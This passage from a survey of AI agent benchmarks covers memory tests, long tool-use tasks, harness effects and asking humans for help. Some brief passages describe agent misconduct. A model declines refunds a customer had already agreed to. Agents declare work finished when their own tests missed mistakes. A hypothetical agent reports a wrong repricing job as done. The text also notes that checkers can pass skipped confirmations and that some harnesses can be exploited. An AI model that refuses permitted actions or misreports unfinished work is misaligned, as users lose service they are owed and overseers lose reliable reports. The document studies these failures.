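He et al. compare two versions of the GPT-5-mini agent on this task. The version with the full history found the soundbar in its context and bought an articulating mount. The other version used BM25, a standard keyword search, which returned the compatibility rules and the list of mounts but not the record of the second purchase, a clear case of "not retrieved". That agent noted that it didn't know which soundbar it had bought, and chose a low-profile mount.

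In *Beyond Semantic Organization*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) found subtler failures in the same environment. One memory system returned records of what the agent had browsed before its fourth purchase, but not the item it finally bought. Another returned a mixture of correct and mistaken attempts, and the agent then bought an item that the rules excluded.

An agent without memory can still get many single purchases right. Suppose it picks the highest-rated of the five mounts. If ratings have nothing to do with compatibility, that mount has a 60% chance of being one of the three compatible ones, in which case it is also the correct choice. The first purchase needs no memory. A careful agent without memory would therefore get about 67% of purchases right but complete only about 8% of bundles.

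### How MemoryArena scores a run

The success rate (SR) is the share of tasks the agent solves. In shopping and travel, the whole bundle or group plan has to be right. In search, maths and physics, only the last question counts.

The progress score (PS) gives credit for each completed subtask. For $N$ tasks, where task $i$ has $n_i$ subtasks and the agent passes $p_i$ of them,

$$\text{PS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{n_i}$$

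The soft progress score (sPS) also gives credit for part of a subtask. If subtask $j$ of task $i$ has $c_{ij}$ constraints and the agent satisfies $q_{ij}$ of them,

$$\text{sPS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i}\frac{q_{ij}}{c_{ij}}$$

A bundle with four correct purchases out of six has a progress score of 0.67 and counts as a failure in the success rate. A traveller's plan that meets eight of ten constraints adds nothing to the progress score but earns a soft score of 0.8. The soft score is useful mainly in travel, where the success rate and progress score are close to zero.

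These scores can be far apart even if an agent's memory works moderately well. With full history, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a shopping progress score of 0.79 and a success rate of 0.12. If each purchase had an independent 79% chance of being right, the agent would complete 24% of bundles, so much of the gap exists because a bundle succeeds only when every purchase is right. The rest may come from later purchases being harder than the first.

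In search tasks, an agent's success rate is sometimes higher than its progress score. The agent with BM25 got the final answer right in 28% of tasks, although its progress score was only 0.09. One reason is that the last session restates the original question in full, so an agent can ignore its earlier work and start again. Success on a search task therefore doesn't prove that the agent remembered anything.

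### The first results

He et al. tested 13 systems. Their success rates, averaged with equal weight across the five environments, ranged from 0.09 to 0.20. The table compares the systems that used GPT-5-mini as the agent.

| Success rate with GPT-5-mini | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
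| Five memory systems, mean | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Four retrieval systems, mean | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

This table doesn't support the figure of 40 to 60% that one survey of agent memory gives for MemoryArena. Numbers of that size appear in the MemoryArena paper only for physics and for the partial-credit scores in shopping and travel.

All five memory systems averaged lower than full history. The best, with an average of 0.20, was embedding retrieval, a simple system that searches the raw transcripts for passages with a similar meaning. He et al. suggest that compressed and rearranged notes are harder for a model to reason over than a verbatim record, and that nobody has trained the agent to work with these memory systems.

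External memory helped most in search, where full history scored 0.06 and eight of the nine other systems scored between 0.10 and 0.28. Search transcripts are by far the longest, so there is more to gain from leaving material out. The table from He and colleagues does not show the consistent gains they report in maths and physics. Every memory system did worse than full history in both subjects. Three of the four retrieval systems did slightly better than full history in maths, and only one did better in physics, by two problems out of 20.

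A search transcript shows how memory can do harm. The agent had to identify a person, and the first condition was only that the person's first degree came from a different university than their later ones. That is true of millions of people, but the agent answered "Barack Obama". In the following sessions it looked for evidence that Obama met the other conditions, and it gave his name as the final answer with 95% confidence. It would have done better to start fresh with the full question.

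For every system, the share of tasks with a correct $k$-th subtask also fell as $k$ rose. In search, it fell fastest with full history. In maths, physics and travel, it fell more slowly with retrieval systems than with memory systems, probably because these tasks depend on exact details that notes tend to leave out.

For the travel tasks, He and colleagues also sorted the constraints by how many links separated them from the original plan. With the full history, the agent satisfied 48% of constraints zero links away, 29% of those one link away, 21% at two links, 18% at three and 15% at four. Each figure counts only cases where the agent had met the preceding constraints. Since the agent had everything in context, these failures are "retrieved but not used".

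To approximate a perfect memory, He and colleagues then gave the full-history agent the correct results of all earlier sessions, with short descriptions of how to reach them. Success rose by 16 percentage points in maths, by 5 in travel and search, and by less than 2 in shopping. So something other than memory causes most of the shopping failures. In one case, GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable moisturiser it found, although its instructions were to choose the cheapest and the list included a cheaper one.

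Retrieval and memory systems made the agent slower. GPT-5-mini took an average of 74 seconds per session with full history, 90 to 107 seconds with retrieval systems, and 99 to 133 seconds with memory systems. The size of the delay is uncertain because some systems rank differently in the paper's figures for whole tasks.

### Later MemoryArena scores

Several later studies used MemoryArena to test new memory systems. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (August 2026) reports an average success rate of 20.5% for MemoryLake, against 13.6% for the best of three alternatives. Chen and Paracha report 18.3% for Leto.

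MAGE, a system by Chen, Lai and colleagues, has the highest scores. It arranges an agent's history as a tree. When the agent finishes part of a task, a summary replaces the detailed steps, and a language model checks the summary against the instructions. If the model finds a mistake, the agent returns to an earlier point and starts a new branch, leaving the failed one out of its active history.

| Study | Agent model | Full history | Best other system |
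|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 0.16 | 0.20 (embedding retrieval) |
| He and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.26 (embedding retrieval) |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.38 | 0.44 (MAGE) |
| *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* | GPT-5-mini | at most 0.14 | 0.21 (MemoryLake) |
| Chen and Paracha | GPT-5-mini | 0.15 | 0.18 (Leto) |

The averages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B are calculated from the published scores for each environment. Changing the agent model made more difference than changing the memory. With full history and no special memory system, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, scored more than twice as high as GPT-5-mini. None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026, so the low scores don't show the limits of current AI.

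A weak agent can also hide differences between memory systems. *Harness the Memory* (2026) reports soft progress scores of 2.6% to 4.0% on travel tasks for the small model Qwen3-8B, across many kinds of memory. GPT-5-mini had reached 52% with full history.

MAGE's lead comes partly from checking the agent's work and letting it try again, not only from better memory. Without the check, it completed 32.7% of shopping bundles, about the same as full history at 33.3%. In travel, it still led, 10% to 5%. MAGE also used 55% fewer tokens than full history, which would make it attractive even at equal scores.

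Chen and Paracha added a control missing from the original paper, an agent with no memory at all. It averaged 10.6%, more than half of Leto's score. It solved 30% of the physics tasks, 15% of the maths tasks and 8% of the search tasks, compared with 3% of the search tasks for the agent with full history. Many of MemoryArena's successes are therefore possible without memory, even though its sessions were carefully linked.

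Leto's lead of 0.35 points over the next-best system, Letta, is too small to mean much, because the average gives the 20 physics tasks as much weight as the 270 travel tasks, and a single physics problem is worth a whole point. Physics also accounted for 12 of MemoryLake's 20.5 points.

Comparing results with the control without memory shows how often memory helps and how often it hurts. With Leto, 15.3% of shopping purchases changed from wrong to right, and 8.0% changed from right to wrong. With Mem0, 7.8% changed from wrong to right and 11.6% from right to wrong, so Mem0 hurt more often than it helped. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since an agent's choices can vary from run to run.

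Leto's advantage over the no-memory baseline grew along the chain, as expected if memory is responsible. In search, it rose from zero at the first question to about 14 points at the eighth. In shopping, it rose from 1.3 points at the first purchase to 7.3 at the sixth. Memory is empty at the first purchase, so the 1.3 points roughly indicate the noise.

### MERIT: ruling out success without memory

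MERIT, the benchmark in *When Does Memory Help?*, has shorter and simpler tasks than MemoryArena but stricter controls. The agent works through groups of four to six linked sessions in customer support, IT operations or personal assistance. In one session, for example, a customer and the agent agree on a partial refund of $40, but the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. In a later session they may change the amount to $55. Finally, the customer asks for the agreed refund without stating the amount. The agent succeeds only if the right amount ends up in the company's database.

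An automatic check confirms that the correct value doesn't appear in the final session's instructions or in the initial database, where the agent could find it without remembering it. Each value is also unique within its group of sessions, so the agent can't get it from another task.

Some early agents issued the refund as soon as the customer mentioned it, so the final session counted as a success even though the agent had done nothing in it. As a further safeguard, MERIT now gives credit only if the database changes from wrong to right during that session.

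With these controls, GPT-4.1-mini without memory scored zero on memory-dependent tasks in all nine combinations of domain and difficulty. It scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on tasks that didn't need memory, so the tools and instructions did not cause the failures. MERIT's scores are therefore much easier to interpret than MemoryArena's, because success on a memory-dependent task is very good evidence that the agent remembered something.

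The hardest tasks involve a fact that changes partway through, such as the refund that rose from $40 to $55. The ranges below cover the three domains.

| Success on updated facts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Summary, rewritten after each session | 1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.80–1.00 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 0.70–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.90–0.93 |
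| Embedding retrieval | 0.30–0.95 | 0.45–0.70 | 0.37–0.70 |

Embedding retrieval, the best system in the original MemoryArena tests, was the worst here. A search for the refund finds both the $40 and $55 amounts, and nothing in the retrieved text shows which is newer. The fact store replaces the old amount with the new one, and a summary usually keeps only the latest. With full history, the agent can see the order of events. A hybrid of the fact store and retrieval did worse than the fact store alone, because retrieval brought the old values back.

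Even when embedding retrieval found the latest value, the agent often failed to act on it. In the first round of tests, GPT-4.1-mini had the value in its context in 55 sessions and used it in 30 of them (55%). A program checked for this by searching the agent's tool calls for the value. A person who reviewed 100 cases found seven in which the program had missed the agent using the value, mostly because of different formatting, and none in which it had wrongly counted the value as used. The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 55%.

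These failures count as "retrieved but not used", but they are partly retrieval failures. The agent often received both the old and the new value without the dates that would have made it easy to choose between them.

MERIT also deliberately corrupted memory in the customer-support tasks, replacing or supplementing 10% or 30% of records with outdated facts, contradictions or irrelevant material. Outdated facts did the most damage, lowering the hybrid's success by 25 percentage points at the 30% rate, the only statistically significant effect. The fact store lost 20 points when a language model extracted the facts, but at most 5 when hand-written rules did so, because the rules rejected many of the bad records.

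Finally, MERIT counts the cost of every call to a model, including those that maintain the memory. It then divides the improvement in success by the additional cost:

$$\text{marginal utility} = \frac{\text{success with memory} - \text{success without}}{\text{cost with memory} - \text{cost without}}$$

On the easiest customer-support tasks, a session cost $0.00046 without memory and $0.00066 with the fact store, which raised success from 0 to 1, or close to 5,000 extra successes per extra dollar. Full history cost $0.00126 per session and gave the fewest extra successes per dollar; the best system in each domain gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as many. The groups have only four to six sessions, so full history would compare even less well with a hundred customers. All the costs are fractions of a cent, though, and a wrong refund would matter far more to most businesses.

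A test with Claude Opus 4.8 shows that an agent can remember something and still choose not to act on it. When given the full history, it succeeded on only 75% of updated refunds, while weaker models scored 100%. It quoted the right amounts but declined to pay them, because the only evidence for them was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. Instead it asked for a supervisor's confirmation, as many companies would want. The researchers therefore recommend comparing each model's score with its own score under full history, to separate caution from forgetting.

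### Tool calls with missing details

A user who has already discussed a trip may ask an assistant to "book that flight". The assistant has to fill in the airport, date and seat from earlier conversations. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 tasks of this kind, built from 2,029 sessions of tool use and ordinary chat.

To build each task, a language model first wrote a complete tool call whose values all came from the earlier conversations, then wrote a user request that left those values out. A filter removed requests that still contained any of the values. Another model then tried to reconstruct the call from only the request and the tool's documentation, and the researchers kept the task only if that model failed. Human reviewers judged that 91.3% of a sample of 200 tasks needed memory.

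The main score is F1, which combines the share of the agent's values that are right with the share of required values it supplies. In a comparison of search methods, the agent scored 10.0 out of 100 with no access to memory. It could still guess some values because the filter removed only requests that revealed the whole call. The best search method raised the score to 30.7, and giving the agent exactly the right records raised it to 53.8.

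Shen and colleagues conclude that finding the right records is the main bottleneck, but their figures could equally support the view that it is not. Perfect retrieval added 23 points and still left the agent 46 points short of a perfect score. Part of that shortfall had little to do with memory. Models often invented values for settings that the user had never mentioned and that should have stayed at their defaults, and they miscopied long addresses and identifiers. The tests used Qwen2.5 models from 2024, and newer models would probably lose fewer points to these errors.

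Shen and colleagues sorted the errors by cause. "Not retrieved" was the largest category even for the strongest memory systems, but the share of errors that were "retrieved but not used" grew as the systems improved. Scores also depended on where the relevant facts appeared in the history. With the memory system A-Mem, F1 fell from about 36 when the earliest relevant fact was in the first quarter of the history to about 25 when it was in the second.

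Mem2ActBench scores only the text of a single tool call and never runs the call. In MERIT or MemoryArena, by contrast, an agent may get an error message and correct itself, or make a mistake that spoils later steps. Without these effects, errors in Mem2ActBench are easier to diagnose, but the test is less like real work.

### Scores with and without memory

In *MEMGYM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea of ProductQA's memory ablation to coding, conversation, web use and research. They run the same model with and without a memory component and call the difference in score the memory gain.

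In three of MemGym's five tracks, which use existing benchmarks, the memory component works within one long run, compressing older material when the context reaches 100 messages or 32,000 tokens. These tracks therefore test whether an agent can keep working from a summary, not whether it can use notes from an earlier session.

| Type of task | Agent model | Kind of memory | Without | With | Gain, points |
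|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 42.8% | 42.8% | 0.0 |
| Coding | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 44.0% | 43.0% | −1.0 |
| Coding | GPT-OSS-120B | Summary | 22.3% | 19.1% | −3.2 |
| Customer service | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 50.0% | 58.7% | +8.7 |
| Customer service | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Structured notes | 57.6% | 60.1% | +2.5 |
| Web use | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Structured notes | 34.3% | 38.6% | +4.3 |
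| Web use | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 34.3% | 35.0% | +0.7 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how easily the agent can recover lost information. A coding agent can reopen a file, so a summary adds little and may omit something. A customer's earlier request exists only in the conversation, and a web page may not show which items the agent has already dealt with.

This explanation is plausible, but the customer-service figures are less reliable than they look. Without memory, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 50.0% in one comparison and 57.6% in the other, although both used 288 tasks. That 7.6-point gap is almost as large as the biggest gain in the table.

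Xu and colleagues built the other two tracks themselves, one on code and one on research questions that require several linked facts. On the research track, models first scored between 0.70 and 0.85 without memory because they knew the answers from their training data. The researchers then replaced the names, numbers and dates in the questions and documents with invented ones. After this change, the agent without memory scored 0.009 on questions that needed five or six linked facts, while A-Mem, the best system at that length, scored 0.518. The agent without memory still scored 0.33 on questions with three linked facts, so the replacements didn't remove every shortcut.

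Holding the model fixed doesn't completely isolate the effect of memory, because once a summary leads an agent to take a different action, everything after that can differ too. Xu and colleagues point out that the memory gain therefore measures a memory component's effect on one model, and another model might gain more or less from it.

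## Testing tool use over long tasks

The agent in ProductQA can only read from its database, so it can never damage the catalogue. Without the database, it consulted the expert far more often. Longer tests of tool use also let the agent make changes, such as cancelling orders, moving appointments and editing code, and every change stays in place for the next tool call. A benchmark can then score the agent on the changes it made instead of relying on its description of them.

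### A shop whose records change

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, an online shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which can change the records. The agent can reach the database only through these tools, and it receives a written policy. The software enforces some of the policy's rules, for instance by refusing a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, and leaves others to the agent. At the airline, for example, the free baggage allowance depends on membership and cabin class, and the agent has to work out how many bags to charge for.

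A language model plays the customer. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. The shop allows one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to calculate both savings, tell her the amounts, and return the bottle, which saves more.

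When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct one and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts in dollars. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the database matches and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the messages contain the required information. Otherwise they are 0. The agent can word its replies as it likes and look things up in any order. This works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4-turbo and checked the tasks that it rarely or never solved for ambiguous instructions.

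Later benchmarks have larger worlds. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) simulates 22 services, including email, banking and travel booking, with 288 tools. Its records can change without any message to the agent. For example, a flight may be delayed, and an agent that doesn't check again can end up with a useless plan. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), the world is a computer that the agent controls by typing commands in one long session. The state consists of the files the agent leaves behind. The 46 tasks range from games to chip design.

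### What the checkers miss

τ-bench's policy requires the agent to get Mei's confirmation before returning the bottle. If the agent skips this step, the database looks exactly the same and the run passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. An agent that does nothing at all would also pass the database check on any task where the correct outcome is no change.

Comparing the whole database catches unwanted changes, such as the agent cancelling a second order by mistake. A state checker that inspects only selected records can miss them. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) audits 87 tasks from AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, which uses business software, for side effects that the checkers miss.

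Software benchmarks usually use hidden tests to check whether the agent's program behaves as it should. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, the agent gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 original programs include large projects such as the database SQLite. The agent has up to a thousand steps and six hours. Another agent, which had access to the source code, wrote the tests, and each test has to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy.

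Hidden tests miss faults in features they don't cover. They can also be unfair if they require behaviour that the agent had no reasonable way to discover. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks, adds controls for unfair and duplicated tests. Duplication matters because if 30 of 100 tests check the same date format, a single mistake loses the agent 30% of the score.

When a task has no single correct output, benchmarks often grade it with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for 90 of its 100 everyday tasks. In one, the agent has to recommend a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that determine the budget and timing. A saved listing shows one bistro as open, but an email confirms a private event there that evening.

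In 846 attempts, agents picked the right restaurant 828 times but passed only 220 times, because an attempt had to meet every criterion to pass. In 518 attempts the only fault was a missing source. The request asked for the files, so these agents failed to follow instructions, though many users would have been happy with the restaurant. The rubric also can't show whether an agent read the files, since an agent could name the right ones after seeing only their titles.

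A model that grades against rubrics can make mistakes. ShellBench's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also competed in the benchmark and came third. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) is more cautious with code. It bases its main score on hidden tests alone and reports the judge's marks only for reference. Human checks also help, but none of the three methods is reliable by default. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) cites audits of widely used agent benchmarks that found incomplete checkers and harnesses that agents could exploit.

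### Succeeding every time

A shop that handles thousands of returns needs an agent that gets the same kind of request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ repeated runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, which suits work where someone can look through the attempts and pick out a successful one.

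If each run succeeds independently 80% of the time, four runs all succeed with probability $0.8^4 = 0.41$, and eight all succeed with probability 0.17. At least one of four succeeds 99.8% of the time, so the same agent can look nearly perfect or rather unreliable, depending on whether one success is enough or every run must succeed.

In practice, researchers run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. They then calculate

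$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs and $k=4$, this gives $15/70 = 0.21$. Simply raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 0.32, which on average is too high.

GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single runs in the shop (pass^1), and its chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task (pass^8) was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever. An agent that always solved the same 61% of tasks would have a pass^8 of 61%. The decline from pass^1 to pass^k therefore measures how much of an agent's failure is due to inconsistency.

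Current models show a similar pattern on ShellBench. In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it passed at least once on 75.1% of tasks and every time on 48.8%, so its results were mixed on about a quarter of tasks. Koc notes that some of this variation may come from the judge, which marked each attempt only once.

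Microsoft's ThinkingBox sets a stricter standard. It checks the records an agent leaves behind and tests whether the agent can succeed twenty times in a row (Kundu, 2026, *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*). An agent needs about a 97% chance of success on each run to have an even chance of twenty straight successes.

### The later τ-benchmarks

τ²-bench keeps the shop and the airline and adds 114 telecom tasks, as *MUA-RL* (2025) recounts. In these, the simulated customer has tools as well, as in technical support, where the caller may have to change a setting on their own phone. The agent can't do everything itself, so it also has to give good instructions. *Remember When It Matters* reports a score of 55.0% on τ²-bench for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, before the addition of a separate memory agent.

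The newest member of the family appears to be Hyper-τ-bench, from September 2026. Unlike the earlier benchmarks, it requires a coding agent to build a working AI agent. *Can AI build your agent?* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reports a best score of 23.9%. The name comes from *Benchmarks keep exposing the same uncomfortable thing* (claudenews, 2026), a short commentary that puts a Claude model in first place. A low score is not evidence that current models are poor at customer service, because building an agent and serving customers are different skills.

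### Subtasks alone and in whole projects

A τ-bench task is one conversation, whereas *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) tests whether agents can finish entire everyday projects, which can take thousands of steps. Its 32 projects, collected from people with varied backgrounds, take place in a simulated world of 70 web applications and 194 services that keep their state. Later subtasks depend on decisions, calculated values and files from earlier ones. State checkers and rubrics together apply an average of 195 criteria to each project.

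The best model fully completed 31.5% of subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a fuller one. No combination of model and harness finished a project. As with MemoryArena's shopping bundles, one mistake can make the whole project fail. If finishing a project means meeting all 195 criteria, an agent with an independent 99% chance of meeting each one would finish only 14% of projects. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the actual share would be somewhat higher, but an agent that completes fewer than four in ten subtasks is still far from finishing whole projects.

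The most informative part of HandsOffBench is a control in which Chua scored a subset of the subtasks both alone and within the whole project, using the same criteria. Agents did substantially worse within the project, so the difficulty of the individual subtasks cannot fully explain their failures there.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Gupta, 2026) reports a similar gap in programming. Ten coding agents completed an average of 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% in chains of 20, where each request built on the agent's own earlier work. The gap may not carry over to everyday projects, but it shows that scores on separate tasks can reveal little about performance on a long job.

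Gupta traces the problem to mistakes that the agents overlooked. Once someone had checked it, agent-written code was nearly as good a base for further work as human code. But the agents declared a request finished when their own tests passed. If those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often.

Inherited mistakes are one possible cause of the drop in HandsOffBench. Another is the much longer context within a project, where old material may distract the agent. *No Reset*, whose histories reach 900,000 tokens, comes closer to isolating the effect of long context, because its agents don't need their earlier answers to be right. HandsOffBench's control measures both effects together. Users probably care about the combined effect, but developers can learn less from it about what to fix.

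Agents can pass nearly every test and still leave a product that doesn't fully work. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) has agents build 17 web products through a total of 241 feature requests, then runs 544 test plans on the results. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds worked completely. The gap again arises mostly because a build must pass all of its plans to count as fully working. With an average of 32 plans per product, a 98% pass rate would produce about 52% fully working builds if failures were independent.

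These scores are also rising quickly. On the products that Catasta made public, one model family's share of fully working builds rose from 3% to 53% over three releases, while the cost per build fell by more than half. The agents tested on HandsOffBench finished no projects, but that may soon change too.

### AgencyBench: ninety tool calls

*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) falls between benchmarks of single tasks and those of whole projects. It groups 138 tasks into 32 scenarios of one to five tasks each, with later tasks building on the results of earlier ones. In one scenario, the agent writes a browser version of the board game Gomoku and adds features to it over five tasks. Programs check results that have a clear right answer. For games and web pages, one language model grades the code and another grades screenshots and recordings. On a sample of 50 tasks, the models' grades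 agreed closely with those of human experts.

Li and colleagues measure length by tool calls and tokens, while METR bases its time horizon on how long people take to do a task. They give averages of 90 tool calls and a million tokens per scenario, which works out to about 21 calls per task. These averages don't match the paper's own results, in which nine models averaged 53 rounds of tool calls and 2.2 million tokens per scenario. Only GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.6 came close to or exceeded 90 rounds.

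The model receives its context again at every step, so a total of a million tokens can count the same text many times. If Li and colleagues counted this way, the agent's context averaged roughly 40,000 tokens per step rather than a million.

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest score of the nine models, at 56.5%, and the lowest score was 27.0%. These scores are the share of the rubric met, so they aren't comparable with HandsOffBench's, which count only fully completed subtasks. When a task scored below 60%, a simulated user told the agent which criteria it had failed and why, and the agent could try again.

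### The model's share and the harness's share

Li and colleagues also ran six models on ten of the scenarios, using three harnesses. One was their own, and the other two were Anthropic's and OpenAI's general toolkits for building agents.

| AgencyBench score, % | Li and colleagues' harness | Anthropic's harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
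| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's harness and overtook GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues think models do better in their own developer's harness, but most of the evidence is this one result. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's harness, and two models from other companies also did best in Anthropic's. The comparison also used only ten scenarios. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on these ten and 34.2% on all 32 in the same harness, so the choice of scenarios can affect scores as much as the choice of harness.

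ShellBench has data on 84,600 attempts by 19 models in five harnesses. Koc and colleagues calculated the gap between the best and worst model within each harness, and between the best and worst harness for each model. Across 18 models, the median gap was 47.9 percentage points between models and 8.3 between harnesses. Among the five best models, it was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 between harnesses.

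| ShellBench pass rate, % | Pi | Hermes | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 63.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.6 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 56.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.6 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 63.7 |

The top-scoring model depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra leads in Pi and Codex, Claude Fable 5.2 in Hermes and Claude Code, and GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenClaw. A rough calculation from the repeated attempts suggests that chance would produce a gap of only about two points among five equally good harnesses, so most of these differences look real. There is less evidence that models do best in their own developer's harness. Claude Fable 5.2 does better in Hermes than in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra does slightly better in Pi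 than in OpenAI's Codex.

The model's share also depends on which models and harnesses are tested. The 47.9-point gap is large because the list includes models that pass fewer than 20% of attempts, while all five harnesses are finished products. Adding a badly written harness would increase the harness's share. The pattern still makes sense, because a harness can't do much for a weak model but can easily determine the order among strong ones. A score without the name of the harness is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the leading models.

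Gains attributed to a harness can also come from a second model within it. *Remember When It Matters* adds a memory agent that sends reminders to an otherwise unchanged agent. With these reminders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on command-line tasks and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-bench. But the reminders came from Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. When Opus 4.6 was itself the agent, adding the memory agent raised its score by only about 2.5 points on each benchmark. Much of Sonnet's gain may therefore come from Opus's judgement.

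The division of work between model and harness also changes with newer models. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared a single coding agent with one that delegates work to several others. On randomly drawn tasks, delegation raised the pass rate on hidden tests by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost. The gain was larger on hard tasks, but a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent achieved most of it when given one extra sentence telling it to examine the reference program first. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the gain shrank because the single agent checked its work more often without that instruction.

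A larger harness can make an agent worse. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, written skills and specialist agents in stages, and retests the agent on tasks from earlier stages. Even with the same model, the agent can fail tasks it used to solve. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7% after more specialist agents were added.

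## Testing whether agents know when to ask a person

Most tests of tool use give the agent everything it needs, so it seldom has a good reason to ask for help. Real instructions leave things out. Suppose the owner of the headphone shop tells the agent to mark down the slow sellers before the weekend. The agent can look up the sales figures, but nobody has told it what counts as slow or how big the discount should be. If it guesses, it may reprice forty products wrongly and report that the job is done. But asking about every detail, including those in the database, would save the owner little or no work.

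ProductQA tests a simpler version of this decision, in which the agent only has to judge whether it would answer correctly by itself. In the shop, the agent has to notice that a detail is missing and work out that it can't find that detail anywhere before it can ask a useful question. A test of this needs gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing, because otherwise a lucky guess would score as well as a good question.

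### Blockers

The data company Scale AI released *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks involve changes to real software, and half ask for a database query that answers a question. The researchers took the tasks from two existing benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro and BIRD, and kept ones that leading models could usually solve. Human annotators then added three to five blockers to each task, 1,131 in all.

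| Type of blocker | Share | Software example | Database example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | A parser needs a fallback value that nobody has specified | Count the "quick" pit stops, with no time limit for "quick" |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | Handle part of a version number "appropriately", when several ways would be consistent | List "countries in the Middle East", whose borders vary by user |
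| Contradiction | 22% | One source gives administrators a privilege and another denies it | Report on northern California, but for schools in the south |

Every blocker has one correct resolution, stored only in a registry that the agent can't read. The annotators had to avoid values that an experienced developer would guess, such as three retries or port 8080. Resolving one blocker must not reveal another, so a task with four blockers needs at least four good questions.

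Each task must clear two automatic checks to enter the benchmark. The reference models may pass it at most 5% of the time when they can't ask questions, which excludes tasks they could pass by guessing. At least one model must also pass it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers it could have asked for, which excludes tasks that are too hard even with that information.

The agent asks its questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, to compare each question with the registry. The tool returns either the resolution of one blocker or the words "irrelevant question". A question that covers two blockers gets only one answer and a very broad question gets none, so the tool is probably stricter than a real colleague would be.

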